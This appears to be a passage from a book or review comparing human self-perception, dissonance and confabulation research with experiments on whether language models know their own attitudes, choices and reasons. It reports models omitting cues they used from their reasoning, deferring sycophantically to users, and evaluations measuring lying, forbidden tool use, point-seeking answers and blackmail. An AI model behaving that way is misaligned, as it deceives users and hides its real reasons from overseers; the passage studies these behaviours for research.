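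*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemma 2, to simulate participants in three classic experiments, including the one with the pegs. The model followed a different series of steps for each theory. In the "Festinger" version, it listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts among them and chose a way to resolve any that mattered. In the "Bem" version, it answered three questions about the character's behaviour, with no step for conflict. A third version followed a theory in which only threats to one's self-image cause conflict. All three versions reproduced the human pattern in all three experiments. This shows that quite different processes can produce the same ratings, but it is not evidence about which theory is true of people, because the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until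 the results were stable.

Observers who know more do not always agree with the people they watch. *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (Calder, Ross and Insko, 1973) paired each participant with an observer who saw him do the dull task and then praise it. The observers' estimates of how much participants enjoyed the task closely followed the participants' own ratings in most respects. However, observers gave their lowest estimates for people who had freely chosen to praise the task, whereas theories such as Bem's predict that these estimates would be the highest. Perhaps observers thought that someone who volunteered to mislead a stranger was a liar, and so did not believe the praise.

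### What people remember of their earlier attitude

Bem's observers also lacked the students' experience of sitting through the tasks, when the students presumably knew that they were bored. In 1968 Russell Jones and colleagues objected that the observers' answers matched the students' only because nobody had told the observers what the student thought before he was paid.

Bem and Keith McConnell replied in 1970 that participants may not have access to their earlier attitudes either. They recorded students' opinions on how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, they had the students write essays against their own position, and then asked what they had said the week before. The students had changed their minds without noticing, and their recollections resembled the attitudes people express after writing such an essay rather than their original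 answers.

Bem and McConnell asked people to recall their old attitudes only after the essay, so the memory errors fit either theory. If people no longer had their old attitude in mind when they wrote, it is hard to see how it could have clashed with the essay. But a dissonance theorist can answer that the clash came first, and that people ended it by misremembering their old opinion. Under either theory, the finding matters for anyone relying on self-reports, because people can sincerely say "I've always thought so" and be wrong about an opinion they wrote down a week earlier.

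### Discomfort or inference

To separate the theories, psychologists needed a result that depended on discomfort. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, used a placebo to look for one, much as Nisbett and Schachter had done with electric shocks. They gave each of 77 male freshmen a pill and told him that it would make him tense, relax him or have no effect. The students then wrote essays against their own views, some with a clear choice about whether to do so and some without.

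If discomfort drives the change of attitude, a student who can blame the pill for his tension has no reason to change his mind. As this predicts, Zanna and Cooper found that among students with a choice, those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes, while those who expected it to relax them changed the most. Self-perception theory cannot easily explain this, because knowing about the pill would not help an observer judge whether the writer believes his essay.

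In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory were both right, but about different cases. Most people accept a range of positions on an issue. The researchers had some people argue for a position within that range and others for one outside it, and gave some of them an external cause to blame for any tension. Having something to blame prevented attitude change only when people argued for a position they rejected. When they argued for a more extreme position that they could still accept, their attitudes shifted anyway. So people seem to infer their attitude from their behaviour when the two are compatible, and to feel discomfort when they are not. This fits Bem's condition, because someone who finds several positions acceptable has only a vague internal cue about which one is theirs.

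The evidence for discomfort was mixed. Robert Croyle and Cooper reported in *Dissonance arousal* (1983) that people who freely chose to write against their views showed more bursts of sweating, a common sign of arousal, but did not change their attitudes. They may have blamed the recording equipment for their tension, which would reconcile the result with dissonance theory. Some psychologists had already concluded that no experiment could separate the two theories, because each could explain the results the other predicted.

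### The 2024 replication

These essay experiments all use a design called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to act against an attitude and then measure that attitude. Attitudes usually shift more when people feel they had a choice. Both theories predict this, because a writer who was ordered to write the essay has an excuse that prevents discomfort, and his essay is poor evidence of what he thinks.

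Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the paradigm on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The design was based on Croyle and Cooper's first experiment, which had ten people in each condition and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In the new study, some participants were instructed to write an essay against their views, some wrote the same kind of essay but were reminded that they could refuse, and some freely wrote a neutral essay. Having a choice made no significant difference to attitudes, but both groups who argued against their views ended up less opposed to the position they had defended than the group who wrote the neutral essay.

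This result is hard to dismiss because the replication analysed 1,274 people per condition, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a later reply to critics, lists the sample sizes of about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments. Zanna and Cooper analysed about 10 people per condition, Fazio and his colleagues 8, and Bem and McConnell 16. With two groups of ten, a difference has to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to count as significant, so any significant effect will look large, even if the true effect is small or absent.

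The main objection is that the instruction meant to remove choice may not have done so. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that people in the low-choice group rated their freedom at about the midpoint of the scale, so many may have felt free enough for dissonance to occur. Pauer, Linne and Erb added that modern consent forms remind everyone that they can leave. In their reanalysis, people who felt freer also shifted their attitudes more towards the position they had argued in their essay. Sleegers and colleagues reply that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies reported even more freedom, and the researchers still claimed support for dissonance theory. They also note that people with strong opinions might feel less free when writing against those opinions and also be less likely to change them, which would produce the same correlation.

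Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, and their study does not refute Bem's account either. But it undermines the dispute between the two, because psychologists spent decades asking whether discomfort or inference explains why choice matters, and the largest experiment did not find that choice matters. One possible explanation for the shift it did find is that people who spend time thinking of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing, whoever asked for them. Chaiken and Baldwin's questions about recycling did not use this design, so the failed replication does not count against their result, although that result has not been tested on the same scale here.

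### A model's attitude after writing an essay

Self-perception has an obvious mechanism in language models, because what a model has written stays in its context window. Comșa and Shanahan's test with the elephant sentence deliberately used this, but self-perception can also happen when nobody intends it.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. They had it write 600 essays for or against Vladimir Putin, and another 300 on the normal distribution as a control. In half the conversations they told the model it could freely choose which kind to write, but added that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. In the rest they told it what to write. They then introduced what they said was an unrelated task, asking the model to give four ratings of Putin on a seven-point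 scale, based on its "true perceptions" and not on the essay.

| Essay | No choice: average rating | No choice: effect (*d*) | Choice: average rating | Choice: effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

The ratings are in standard deviations from the overall average, and *d* is the distance from the matching control group divided by the typical spread within the two groups. The essays moved the ratings a lot, and offering a choice moved them further in both directions. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference because they assumed a machine has no sense of its own agency. They concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, but stressed that this is probably mimicry and not a sign of consciousness.

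The figures support a more modest description. The shift towards the essay's view was roughly three-quarters as large when the model was told to write the essay as when it was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part of the shift could be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes further positive text more likely.

Their description of the effects as enormous by human standards is misleading, because *d* divides the change in ratings by the spread. In a human experiment the spread reflects disagreement between people, but here it reflects variation between repeated runs of one model, which is probably much smaller. The same change in ratings would then produce a larger *d*.

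The human benchmark is uncertain too. Lehr and colleagues call the shift without choice atypical of people and the extra shift with choice humanlike. But in the 2024 replication, people's attitudes shifted after they wrote the essay, and having a choice did not detectably increase the shift.

GPT-4o's ratings look more like those of people judging someone else's essay. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays about Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers thought. The students inferred more extreme attitudes when a writer had chosen his side, but they still assumed he agreed with the essay to some extent when he had no choice. People's writing contains many examples of this inference. A model that has learned it could use it to infer the attitude of the author of the essay in its context, and then answer as that author would. That would be self-perception in Bem's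 sense, and it would require a concept of an author but no access to an attitude.

Another possibility is that the model wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more persuaded by them. To check, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these four ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice, but they cannot capture everything that differs between two sets of essays. A simpler control is to paste the *same* essay into both conversations, so that only the words about choice differ. This is easy to do with a model but impossible with human writers.

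### When the answer belongs to another model

A second experiment changed who had supposedly written the text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They recorded each answer and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. They then repeated the question with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", added advice from a fictional second model, and asked for a final answer.

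A model has no memory of its first answer once that answer is hidden, a condition psychologists cannot create with people. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with the answer visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never switched, and it became more confident even though it had received no new information.

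Kumaran and colleagues then showed Gemma the first answer but attributed it to a different model of similar size, and the pull toward that answer disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. If anything, one would expect another model's answer to have the stronger pull, because it is a second opinion, while seeing its own answer again gives a model no new evidence.

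They also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma merely copies the visible answer, in which case it should copy wrong answers just as readily. When they asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong answer as Gemma's own, it changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. The second was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. However, the visible answer's pull was about as strong with invented cities, whose latitudes Gemma could only look up in the context.

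The test with even numbers also seems to fit Bem's condition. Gemma could easily tell which number was even, and it usually overruled a false record of its own behaviour. It was far less sure about latitudes, and there it relied heavily on what it had apparently said.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model has a drive for self-consistency, but they also offer an explanation that needs no such drive. A visible answer may serve as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it, so that "I said 25.3" becomes a sign that there were grounds for saying 25.3. Bem proposed something similar about attitudes. The label may also have changed how reliable the answer seemed. A model could reasonably trust its own earlier work more than that of an unknown model, even one of similar size, because size is weak evidence of accuracy. Telling the model that both sources are equally accurate would show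 whether ownership itself matters.

### Own text, another's text and a fresh context

Together, these experiments suggest a test for any self-report that might rest on the model's earlier output. The researcher asks the same question in three settings:

1. *Own*: the earlier text is in the context, labelled as the model's.
2. *Other*: the identical text is in the context, labelled as someone else's.
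3. *Fresh*: the text is absent.

If *R* is the average report in each setting, two subtractions separate the influences:

effect of the text itself = R(other) − R(fresh)

effect of ownership = R(own) − R(other)

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the hidden-answer condition serves as the baseline, as the fresh context does. Compared with hiding the answer, showing it lowered the rate of switching by 19.4 percentage points when it was labelled "own" and raised it by 1.9 points when it was labelled "other". The drop in switching therefore depended entirely on the "own" label. We cannot make the same calculation for GPT-4o's opinion of Putin, because Lehr and colleagues did not include an essay labelled as someone else's.

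Adding that condition would also test their interpretation. Suppose GPT-4o reads an essay and learns that another model either freely chose to write it or had no choice. If a sense of self explains the effect of choice, choice should affect GPT-4o's ratings much less when another model wrote the essay. If choice affects the ratings just as much, GPT-4o is responding to what the wording implies about an essay, and the effect can be explained without a sense of self.

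Researchers can change a text's apparent author by adding a sentence ("another model wrote this") or by moving the text from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's. Moving it may also make the model defer to an opinion simply because a user seems to hold it, since developers train models to be helpful to users. It is cleaner to leave the text where it is and change only the sentence about who wrote it.

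Even in a fresh context, a model can infer its attitudes from its own earlier outputs. If a researcher asks ten questions in one conversation, the first answer becomes evidence for the other nine. Lehr and colleagues avoided this by asking each question in a separate branch, although every branch still contained the essay. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they reply. In that reasoning, the gambling model from the first section might imagine a lottery, take the gamble and then base its answer on that choice. Researchers should therefore ask for an immediate answer or check the reasoning for imagined choices. They also have to turn off saved memories from earlier conversations.

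Repeating a question in a fresh context tests different things for different reports. If a model's opinion of Putin disappears in a fresh context, it was never a stable disposition of the model. If a model reports a planted taste for risk just as accurately in a fresh context, it cannot have inferred that taste from earlier choices in the conversation. Later experiments on self-description test separately whether a model reports more accurately when researchers show it a record of its behaviour.

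When the researchers attributed Gemma's own first answer to another model, the pull vanished, so Gemma was relying on the label and not on any trace of having produced the answer. The reverse case is harder to interpret, because Gemma may have rejected the wrong answers about even numbers only because they were wrong, not because it could tell that it had never given them. A test of whether a model can tell its own output from a substitute needs a substitute that the model might plausibly have produced. Psychologists who secretly swap a person's choice likewise use an alternative that the person could have picked.

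## Explanations given when the real cause is hidden or the choice is swapped

Suppose a man picks the more attractive of two photographed faces. A psychologist secretly hands him the other photograph and asks why he chose it, and he says that he liked her smile. He could be doing any of these things:

- *Lying.* He noticed the swap and is making up a reason to avoid an awkward scene.
- *Making an ordinary error.* He correctly remembers choosing someone for her smile, but that was two pairs ago.
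- *Guessing, and saying so.* "I don't remember. Probably her smile." The psychologist can then give the answer little weight.
- *Confabulating.* He believes that the smile was his reason, although he never chose this face, and he doesn't realise that he has just made the reason up.

His words could be the same in every case except the labelled guess, so the psychologist needs other evidence to tell the other cases apart. Nobody can yet establish whether a language model is sincere, so for models "confabulation" describes only the output, a false explanation presented as fact.

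### Split-brain patients

To show that someone is confabulating, a researcher has to know the real cause and know that the person is unaware of it. Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients comes close to meeting both conditions. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of these patients' brains. Anything these patients see to the left of where they are looking reaches only the right half of the brain, and in most people only the left half can speak.

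In the best-known test, which Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, a patient known as P.S. saw a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then had to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand picked a chicken. His left hand, controlled by the right half of the brain, picked a shovel, which goes with snow. The researchers then asked him why he had picked them. The half of his brain that could answer had seen only the claw. P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

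The patient correctly explained why he chose the chicken, but he gave a wrong explanation for the shovel when he could have said that he didn't know. He saw his hand pointing at the shovel and inferred a reason, as an observer who had seen only the claw might have done. This resembles Bem's self-perception, except that he lacked the most important fact. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that keeps producing explanations for what the person does.

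Few people have had this operation, and the halves of a healthy brain do communicate. The case of P.S. therefore shows that a person can fluently explain an action without access to its cause, but not how often healthy people do so. Healthy people's confabulations would also be harder to spot, because they may be plausible, while a patient's often conflict with facts that anyone can check.

### Choice blindness

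In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to catch healthy people confabulating. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of female faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the pairs, he instead slid over a hidden copy of the other face. The participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice.

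People caught only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and faces that looked quite different, they caught no more than 27%. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*. In an earlier computer version, in which people caught 37% of the swaps, eye tracking showed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing, so inattention to the pictures does not fully explain the effect.

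Some explanations were certainly false, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Many fitted both faces because they mentioned features everyone has, such as a nose.

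The stockings study could show only that position had influenced shoppers as a group. With a swapped photograph, a researcher can identify a particular person's explanation as false. But when someone praises the dark hair of a woman he really did choose, the researcher can't tell whether the hair was his reason.

### Comparing real and invented reasons

If people know why they made their real choices, their explanations of those choices should differ from reasons they invent on the spot. Johansson, Hall and colleagues write in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that they originally expected huge differences. In 2005, they found none when raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. For the new study, they recorded 80 people explaining their choices of faces and encouraged some of them to talk for a full minute. After excluding the swaps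 people noticed, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

The researchers compared the two sets on hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns, emotional adjectives, word length and tense. They also counted pronouns, because liars tend to use fewer. Of the 47 comparisons their summary lists for these recordings, two were statistically significant, both in the longer explanations. People used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words, against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7%, against 3.7%) when they talked about a face they had really chosen.

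Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 47 comparisons. Neither difference survives a correction for the number of tests, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same kind of analysis found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues raised the radical possibility that people also confabulate about their real choices, and that truthful explanations are the exception. The similar wording of explanations for real and swapped choices is weak evidence for this. According to the 2006 study, software that looks for lies in a speaker's choice of words is right only about 60 to 65% of the time, and untrained people do no better than chance. If people who know they are lying sound almost the same as people telling the truth, explanations produced in quite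 different ways can sound alike. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that fluency, detail and confidence do not reveal whether an explanation is made up.

### People who notice and stay silent

Some participants may have noticed the swap and politely played along. If so, they were lying, or at least withholding what they had noticed, rather than confabulating.

Johansson and colleagues interviewed participants afterwards to find any who had noticed a swap but not said so. They asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and finally revealed the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. The researchers counted a swap as noticed even if the person also picked out unswapped photographs. On this generous count, people had noticed at most 26% of the swaps.

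Before revealing the trick, the interviewers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned the truth. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to say so. In another study by Johansson, Hall and Sikström, people who took a memory test afterwards often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. People who had only been playing along would have had little reason to continue in a memory test.

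A recent experiment with text had less clear-cut results. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies and choose the better one in each pair, a task AI developers pay people to do so that they can use the judgments to train models. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the next page showed the *rejected* reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu then used language models to sort all the justifications by what they referred to, and checked the results by hand.

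| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the reply selected | 18 | 9% |
| Content from the reply really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content from the swapped-in reply | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

The clearest confabulations are the 42 justifications based on the swapped-in reply. One person had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and this person praised it as "specific and accurate". But the justifications for the 69 people-and-reply combinations in the second row may well be truthful accounts of the original choice, written by people who hardly read the text in front of them. A person can miss a swap without confabulating, so the 91% of swaps that went unchallenged cannot be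 read as a rate of confabulation.

Wu's figures also put a rough limit on silent noticing. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and nine others never objected but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Even if all 20 had noticed every one of their swaps, the other 30 would still have missed 120 of the 200. Silent noticing could therefore raise the detection rate from 9% to 40% at most, unless people also kept quiet in the questionnaire.

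Wu also mentions a 2025 study of pupil size, which suggests that some people register a swap without reporting it. Their explanations could still be sincere, because a person's pupils might react to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of.

### Cues that models leave out

Researchers can hide a cause from a person only with some ingenuity. With a language model they can place a cue in the prompt, remove it and run the same question again:

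1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models mention the cues that influence their answers. In one version, described earlier, the correct option always came first. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

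Those models are long out of date, but two newer models that write out their reasoning first also usually failed to mention the cues they used. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested them in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using cues such as a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a cue, it mentioned the cue in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. The researchers adjusted for answers that would have changed anyway, a problem that Nisbett and Wilson's study of word pairs could address only for groups.

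Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also depend on the cue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported later in 2025 that when a cue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, models nearly always showed in that reasoning that they had used it. A simple cue can change an answer without leaving any trace in the text.

A model's explanation can omit a cue without stating a false reason, since its argument for option C may be sound and may have had some influence on the answer. But if the model would have picked A without the cue, that argument is as incomplete an explanation as the shopper's praise for the knit of her stockings.

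The text also cannot show why the cue is missing, because the wording could be the same in at least two cases. Perhaps nothing in the model's processing identified the cue as a cause, which would be closer to human confabulation. Or perhaps something did, but the model left the cue out because training had favoured reasoning that looks like a proper solution over reasoning that admits to copying a hint, which would be closer to concealment.

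One alternative is to read the model's activations instead of its explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method from Anthropic that does this with two adapted copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In one case, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that the model was reusing a stored answer, and a separate method of tracing its computation confirmed this.

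Šekrst and Geld object that training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is correct about what the activation does. A description could therefore score well and still give a false account of the cause. In the case of the rigged tool, the description is credible because of the second method. A fluent description of a model's internals needs checking against an intervention as much as the model's own explanation does.

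### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu also tried a version of the swap on fifteen language models. Each model chose one reply from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model it had chosen the other reply, with wording such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Most of the models look far better than people at catching a swap, but they had an advantage over people because their original choice, with the reasons for it, was still in the context window.

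To test how much the reasons mattered, Wu repeated the experiment with only a label, such as "Choice: B", as the first answer. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But removing the reasoning significantly raised acceptance in only four of the fifteen models, and one model showed the opposite pattern. Six detected the false attribution almost perfectly with or without the reasoning. Wu's abstract therefore overgeneralizes in saying that detection relies on "shallow text matching" and that removing the reasoning raises blindness to over 50%.

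Accepting a false attribution is also poor evidence that a model failed to detect the error. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive". Told that it had preferred that reply, it praised the same text as clear and relevant, even though its earlier verdict was still in the context. Models readily defer to users. When Wu attributed the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. This deference resembles that of a person who notices a swap but doesn't mention it. Asking a neutral question, such as "Which response did you choose?", would show whether the model failed to find its earlier choice or deferred to the user.

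### Why rereading is not self-knowledge

A model that rejects the false attribution may only have compared its first answer, B, with the user's claim that it chose A. Anyone who had the transcript could do the same. If another model read the conversation and caught the error just as often, the first model would have shown no privileged access to its own choice. Wu did not run that comparison, but the task gives little reason to expect the first model to catch the error more often.

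In the human experiment, the photograph in the participant's hand is the only outward record of his choice, and the experimenter has swapped it for another. To object, the participant has to remember what he chose, or at least notice that he likes this face less. In Wu's experiment with models, the record of the choice stays accurate, and only the user's statement about it is false.

A closer equivalent would be to edit the model's first answer so that the transcript shows A, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with the even numbers. The model would then have no accurate record of its choice to reread, but it could still compare the two replies again, find that it favours B and object. This would be self-simulation, which shows what the model would choose now, rather than memory of its earlier choice. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread", discussed further in a later section,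 also altered the model's own output.

The six models that needed only a label could have been reading the label or choosing again. Wu suggests that they went back to the original replies, but the results fit either explanation. Editing the label would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that relies on the label would defend A, while one that chooses again would tend to object.

### Secret choices that nobody made

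A model may also be asked about a choice when it has no record of one, true or false. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them: "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." He later asked which option they had chosen.

A person can follow this instruction by picking a number and remembering it. A standard language model whose only output is "DONE" has nowhere to keep a choice that differs from one run to the next, because its internal state depends entirely on the text so far:

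same text → same state → same probabilities for the next token

Every run had the same text up to the question, so every run was in the same state. That state could have contained at most one secret choice, yet the answers were spread across the ten options. If they were spread evenly, at least nine in ten would be false. The answers differed only because of random sampling when the model answered.

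When Shkolnikov instead wrote into the prompt that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% probability. They also recovered the number listed beside it in all 160 cases. So the models could keep a secret choice once there was one. In a third version, he let a model pick an option at random and left that pick in the conversation, and later answers followed it about 99% of the time.

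The same was true of explanations. When asked why they had chosen an option, the models justified whichever option the conversation showed as their choice. If the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they gave that reason. Such an explanation can be correct, but only because the model can read the reason in the prompt.

This also changes how to interpret models that seem to change their minds. Earlier in 2026, Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked models about a secret choice and took the shifting answers as a sign that the models' beliefs were drifting. Shkolnikov reproduced the shifting answers when no choice existed, and found that they almost disappeared when there was a choice.

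These results are limited as evidence about confabulation because the models had no way to say that they had made no choice. Shkolnikov required them to answer with a number and scored only the ten numbers, and his request for an explanation required a sentence beginning "I chose index N because". P.S. and the people holding the wrong photograph were free to say that they didn't know. The experiment shows that a model's report of a past choice can be false, but it does not measure how often a model would give such a report if it could decline.

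The argument about identical states also applies only to choices that are supposed to differ between runs. A model could lean towards option 7 in every run, before anyone asks. The gambling model's taste for risk is also present in every run, so a report of it can be true even if nothing in the conversation records it. To find out whether such a report is about this particular model, researchers need to compare it with what the model says about AI assistants in general.

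## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

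Training text contains many explanations of addition, and the model could reproduce one without any information about its own computation. Another model or a schoolchild would probably have given the same explanation. This example covers only one sum done by one model, and it concerns a process rather than a disposition, but it suggests a test that also works for dispositions. If a model's description of itself fits other models just as well, it is not evidence that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

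### Turning self-description into a prediction

Blandfort and Pawar ran this test on a large scale in 2026. They measured how often models did certain things, asked the models to predict those rates, and compared the answers with predictions that required no self-knowledge. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They entered the three more capable models twice, with reasoning on and off, making twelve entries in total.

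Seven of the nine evaluations cover demographic bias in decisions such as loan approvals, giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, accuracy on exam questions, choosing answers that earn points over answers the model believes, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail when something threatens the model's goals. The other two use a simulated airline service desk to measure how often the model breaks the airline's rules and how often it passes the customer to a human.

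Each evaluation measures how often the model misbehaves under several conditions, such as different exam subjects. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is high when the model predicts higher rates for the conditions where it misbehaves more, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

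Measured rates are themselves noisy. If a model would give in 30% of the time in the long run, a rate based on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a correlation below 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeated measurements and calculated how well each pair agreed. The square root of that agreement is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation in which noise outweighed real differences between conditions, because a low correlation there could simply mean that there was nothing measurable to predict.

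They also chose their question formats on one part of the data, wrote down their claims, and then scored the rest once.

### One model giving in to users

The evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how this works for Llama-3.3-70B:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in a subject.
2. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right.
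3. The share of correct answers it then abandons is its rate for that subject.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers describe this situation and ask in how many cases out of 100 the model would change its answer.

Llama predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions could not show where it gives in more. When the researchers showed it the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. They then averaged how often the other models gave in on each subject, without asking Llama anything. This average had a higher correlation with Llama's behaviour, 0.37.

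The example is weak evidence on its own. It covers only 23 subjects, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.20 runs from about −0.23 to 0.57, which easily includes 0.37. The case against self-knowledge rests on averages over roughly 90 combinations of model and evaluation.

### Changing who the question is about

| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
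| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
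| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |

More information clearly helps a model predict its own behaviour, but asking about "you" does not. A model that could see the exact items predicted its own behaviour slightly better when asked about "capable AI agents in general" than when asked about itself. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of asking the model about itself runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so any benefit is probably no larger than 0.03.

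Even when asked the generic-subject question, the model might have imagined its own behaviour and reported that as typical of AI agents, because the descriptions still addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions without "you" and changed only the subject of the final question. The results were again nearly equal, at 0.07 for "you" and 0.06 for a typical assistant. These checks used the six smaller models and the data reserved for development.

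Two sets of answers can also be equally accurate for different reasons. Answers about "you" might contain some private knowledge along with extra errors that cancel its benefit. To look for such knowledge, the researchers compared two differences across conditions:

answer about itself − answer about AI agents in general

the model's own rate − the other models' average rate

If asking about "you" brings out self-knowledge, a model's answer about itself should be higher than the generic one in the conditions where the model really does exceed other models. In four versions of the comparison, the correlation between these two differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 and was never distinguishable from zero. This result is more informative than the tie because it tests directly whether the answers are specific to the model.

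The 0.35 for other models' answers is higher than a single model's answers would typically score, because it comes from an average over several models, and averaging cancels some of each model's mistakes. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behaviour and against each of the others'. On average, the answers score 0.27 against the model's own behaviour and 0.25 against another model's, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

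### When a model consults itself about others

In another check, the researchers showed each model exam questions and asked it to predict how a named model would score. The predictions fit the predicting model's own scores (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to trigger some of the same processing as answering it, and this affects the prediction regardless of which model it is about.

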